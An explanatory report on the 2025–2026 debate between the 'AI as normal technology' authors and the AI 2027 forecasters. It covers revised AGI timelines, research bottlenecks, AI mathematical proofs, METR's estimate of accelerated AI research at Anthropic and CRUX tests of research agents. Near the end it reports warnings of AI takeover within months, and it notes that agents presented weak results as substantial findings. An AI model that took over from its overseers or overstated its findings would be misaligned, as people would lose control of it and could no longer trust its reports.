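The September guide did not make clear what would refute the normal technology thesis. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. A slower path to strong AGI might still fit their framework, though they consider that endpoint too distant to foresee or plan for.

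The AI 2027 authors gave dates. These are their median forecasts for strong AGI:

| Forecaster | When AI 2027 came out, April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

They attribute the delay partly to events and partly to improvements in their timelines model. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model, though the team revised its forecasts again in 2026.

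Because of the later medians, all five authors could agree that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 group agreed "only barely". A forecast with a median of 2030 can still include, for instance, a one-in-three chance of strong AGI before 2029. A year earlier, Narayanan had given AGI no more than a 1% chance by 2029 or 2030. Both figures are consistent with "probably not", but a government that believed the higher one would have reason to prepare at once.

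### Four remaining disagreements

Both groups expect AI to do a growing share of AI research, but they disagree about whether recursive self-improvement can avoid outside bottlenecks. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how the work that AI doesn't speed up limits overall progress. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). When AI does half the work 100 times faster, the whole project goes slightly less than twice as fast. When it does 90% of the work at that speed, the project goes about nine times as fast. AI would have to do about 97% of the work at that speed to reach the 25-fold speed-up that AI 2027 gives for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

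Narayanan and Kapoor apply this law in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They name computing power and data from real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks, and add that others may not be visible until they start to limit progress. For example, few people knew how much the energy supply would matter until companies started spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. On the AI 2027 view, *p* keeps rising because faster research soon leads to ways of automating whatever had resisted automation. Toner and colleagues describe two other possibilities. People might keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so that research moves quickly but still needs them. Or AI might automate the research, but each round of improvement might yield too little to drive the next. In that case the intelligence explosion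 would fizzle even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about outside bottlenecks.

Another disagreement, carried over from the argument about self-driving cars, is whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it would need a feedback loop with the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan extend the argument to an agent that books travel, whose customers may not want it to learn by getting their bookings wrong.

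Toner and colleagues break this disagreement into two questions that researchers could investigate: how much data an AI system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and how often simulations or automated laboratories can replace slow trial and error. A company might automate AI research completely and still lack the data to make its systems useful in farming or medicine, which would give governments some time to respond. Narayanan had considered a similar outcome possible on the Undark podcast in 2024.

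The groups also draw different conclusions from benchmark scores. If a model outscored the best engineers on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing reported problems in real software projects, the AI 2027 group would treat the score as imperfect evidence that AI can take over the coding in AI research. The group gives particular weight to tests closer to that work, such as RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems under time limits.

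Narayanan and Kapoor would infer much less. They think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that a high score doesn't establish the real-world ability the test is supposed to measure. On SWE-Bench, somebody has already identified the problem and an automatic check decides whether the solution works, but an engineer's job includes much that comes before and after. In an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, researchers asked an agent to publish a simple iPhone app, and writing the code was only one of many steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

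Their side later tested this gap in AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of model usage, then asked the papers' own authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, left over half the usage budget unspent and answered criticism mainly by adding caveats. The graders scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written both. The result supports the claim that a gap exists, which the AI 2027 authors had already accepted. It doesn't show how fast newer models will close the gap, which is what the two groups disagree about.

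The joint essay does not settle the summer's dispute over whether other safeguards can work without alignment once AI is far more capable than people. The dispute makes little practical difference for the systems that both groups expected before 2029, so they could write a shared list of policies.

### The forecasts and the mathematics of 2026

Most of the joint forecasts run to 2027 or later. The one about benchmarks is on track, since Kirgis and colleagues list several evaluations in which agents have already beaten human experts at narrow research tasks, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The two groups also expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029, but that forecast began to look doubtful about six months after they published it.

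On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In the best arrangement known, the number of pairs grew only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős believed that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with so small a δ, the advantage over the old arrangement keeps growing as points are added.

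OpenAI's staff chose the problem and outside mathematicians checked the proof, but the model found the argument by itself, using ideas from a distant branch of number theory. It was a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics. The number theorist Arul Shankar said the work showed that AI could have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion with a million-dollar prize, and wrote its results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Computational Complexity, 2026). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released another 706 significant results in October. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about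 the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but it is less clear that Claude produced it "independently". Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Erdős result doesn't raise this question. If mathematics counts as science, the joint forecast was wrong, and more than two and a half years before its date. Although one could argue that the two groups meant only the experimental sciences, which these proofs don't address, they didn't state that limit, and they offered the forecast as one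 of the ways 2029 would resemble 2025.

Other experts had also expected slow progress. Williams notes that expert forecasters had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026 at 10%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The mistake is easier for the AI 2027 team to reconcile with their views, because they had only narrowly accepted the slow forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that mathematics needs no patients, customers or roads. An AI system can try an argument, have a computer check it and try again, much as AlphaZero did with chess. Their framework allows for rapid progress under those conditions, although it didn't lead them to predict this case.

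Williams says this ability may extend little beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis but struggle to plan a wedding. He also says the work resembles the mathematical optimization that makes AI models more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that companies use agents productively to make AI systems faster and cheaper, because a computer can measure the improvement. How much further AI can speed up its own development depends on how much of the remaining research a computer can score, and on whether agents acquire the judgment missing from the two rejected papers.

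## How both positions and the evidence moved in 2026

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the pace of AI progress in 2025 with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave each numerical prediction a score, where 1 means that progress was on schedule and 0.5 means that it ran at half speed. They averaged the scores by category and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

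In AI 2027, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, beginning 21 months after the scenario's publication and ending after 33. Dividing those figures by the 65% pace gives 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Without that adjustment, the July figure would give a range of August 2027 to the end of 2028.

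The 65% average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The best score on a version of SWE-Bench had risen only to 74.5% by mid-2025, below the 85% AI 2027 expected. AI was also speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the team now thought it had overestimated the effect in early 2025. The scenario's takeoff depends on that speedup, so the 65% is a better measure of the AI industry's growth than of how close an intelligence explosion was.

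Most forecasters had expected even slower progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

The AI 2027 team moved its forecasts for automated coding earlier in April, and slightly earlier again in August. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), also introduced a new method. The team had been extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would amount to full automation. It now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain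 is 0.5, and the team assumes that this gain keeps doubling at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### METR's estimate

The team changed its forecast again in November, mainly because of a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October, a few METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

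Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR measured the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

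The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to withhold information that could help other developers.

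Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the full version. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's finding that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which is a reason to give its judgment some weight. But much of the public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, on which Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to do well.

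Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times as much research labor. Cotra explains that AI capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. If both matter equally, research output is proportional to √(*L* × *C*), so making it two to three times as fast with the same *C* takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

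Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". It is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### The forecast for 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The upper part of that range conflicts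 with the joint essay of a year earlier, in which both groups agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

The forecast depends on a conversion of METR's figures. METR's twofold speed-up includes causes other than AI, so the team estimates that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Applying AI's 80% share on a logarithmic scale gives a speed-up of 2^0.8, or 1.74, while applying it to the extra speed gives 1.8. Both calculations round to 1.7 if they start from METR's more exact figure of 1.9. The choice of formula matters much less than METR's own uncertainty. For overall speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, the logarithmic version gives AI speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.4.

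By the team's reckoning, a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of AI 2027. It refers to AI progress as a whole, so it isn't comparable with the scenario's multipliers, which cover only algorithmic progress. The result surprised the team. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

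| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the growing speed-up from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the team's full model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

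These estimates are less independent than they look, because several draw on the same data from METR and Anthropic. The February date also comes from futures to which the model had assigned a very low probability. When the team added the condition that AI's effect had been only 1.2-fold in May, the model's dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modeling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher and China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

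### Doubts about the acceleration

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but had second thoughts within weeks. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the speed-up, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that it did not rule out computing power for experiments. Companies have good reason to give researchers more of this computing power when those researchers become more productive. Tadepalli calculates that if it grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Dividing METR's estimated twofold speed-up by 1.24 leaves a speed-up of about 1.6 to explain, so this objection reduces AI's share but does not eliminate it.

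Tadepalli's doubts about the staff polls are more damaging. Employees responded with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli estimates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to giving up its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and the two companies may differ, but these two factors would have to be very large to explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

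The survey appears in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which also tracks how much research AI agents can do unaided. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which is writing the software that runs a finished model.

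In an earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI had announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. That researcher would still work under human supervision, so the milestone is less demanding than the AI 2027 team's, and its date is later. OpenAI also cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of agents' work.

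In October, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this meant AI helped researchers design, tune and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

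The two statements are compatible if AI does much of the work but something else still determines how fast progress is. Conditions may also have changed, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models between the report and the interview. But the report is better evidence about speed, because it measured progress against an earlier trend, while in the interview an executive was explaining a commercial success. Tadepalli adds that if AI assistance already determined which company leads, DeepMind should not have been able to catch up with rivals that had stronger internal models.

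### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, this caveat had become part of the thesis. In a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan argued that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, which includes a transcript). Stated this way, the thesis no longer contradicts a forecast that such a discontinuity will come in 2027. Any remaining disagreement between the two sides must be about whether it will come and what would follow.

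Narayanan took recursive self-improvement seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it", because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He still predicted in the keynote that jobs would be radically different, and he acknowledged the irony that he and Kapoor had been writing about how lawyers and journalists should adapt, while software engineers and AI researchers had to adapt first. Engineers and researchers who expect AI to replace them may try to get rich before their skills lose value. If AI instead amplifies human work, Narayanan argued, they will have missed the best time in history to build those skills.

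CRUX, a project that Narayanan and Kapoor work on, tries to measure how close AI is to doing research by itself. It produced the experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected the results. The team calls this a shadow evaluation and designed it to avoid the faults of two common methods. Automatically scored tests leave out much of research, such as choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. Blind peer review covers those skills but is inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the accepted ones. In a shadow evaluation, the graders have spent months on the same question, and the agent can't find their answer online.

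The agents proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance. Most runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Nearly all the same failures recurred when the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software.

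CRUX and METR could both be right. METR studied a company where people still direct the research, and AI can speed up such a company by doing the engineering and running the experiments that a computer can score. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also need the judgment that the CRUX agents lacked. The AI 2027 team's February estimate typically assumes that AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The August CRUX results make that hard to believe of the models tested, though Anthropic's internal models may have been better.

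On the day the AI 2027 team published its new forecast, Narayanan and Kapoor announced a nonprofit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) replaces the single contrast between fast and slow with a two-axis chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects.

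People in the top left expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The founders place many AI company leaders there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. People in the bottom right treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them. STABL puts itself in the top right, where people expect both powerful AI and real bottlenecks. The four theses that define its outlook still emphasize slow human and organizational change, but they do not include the word "normal".

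The chart leads STABL's founders to ask how to make drug testing faster, for example by doing more of it on computers and rethinking regulation. Someone else who sees clinical trials as the bottleneck might simply conclude that AI will change little. The founders also criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This program goes beyond predicting slow diffusion, and it separates Narayanan and Kapoor from people who want to preserve the status quo. But neither axis of the chart shows whether AI can take over AI research. STABL studies that question separately, with its own experiments, because it sees a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones.

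### Views from outside the two groups

METR's study moved many observers toward the AI 2027 team's view, though not all the way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed their reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was among the most alarmed, warning that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and he advises against any plan that works only if it arrives then or only if it arrives later.

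The size of the disagreement depends partly on who represents the slower side. In a debate with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's figure is far above Narayanan's earlier estimate for AGI.

Tadepalli thinks much of the reaction to METR's study took for granted that automating AI research would quickly lead to AI mastering other fields. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually doubt this. The AI 2027 team's model treats the move from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as one more stage of AI research. METR's study concerns the automation of AI research, so its evidence would not change the mind of someone who already rejected that assumption.
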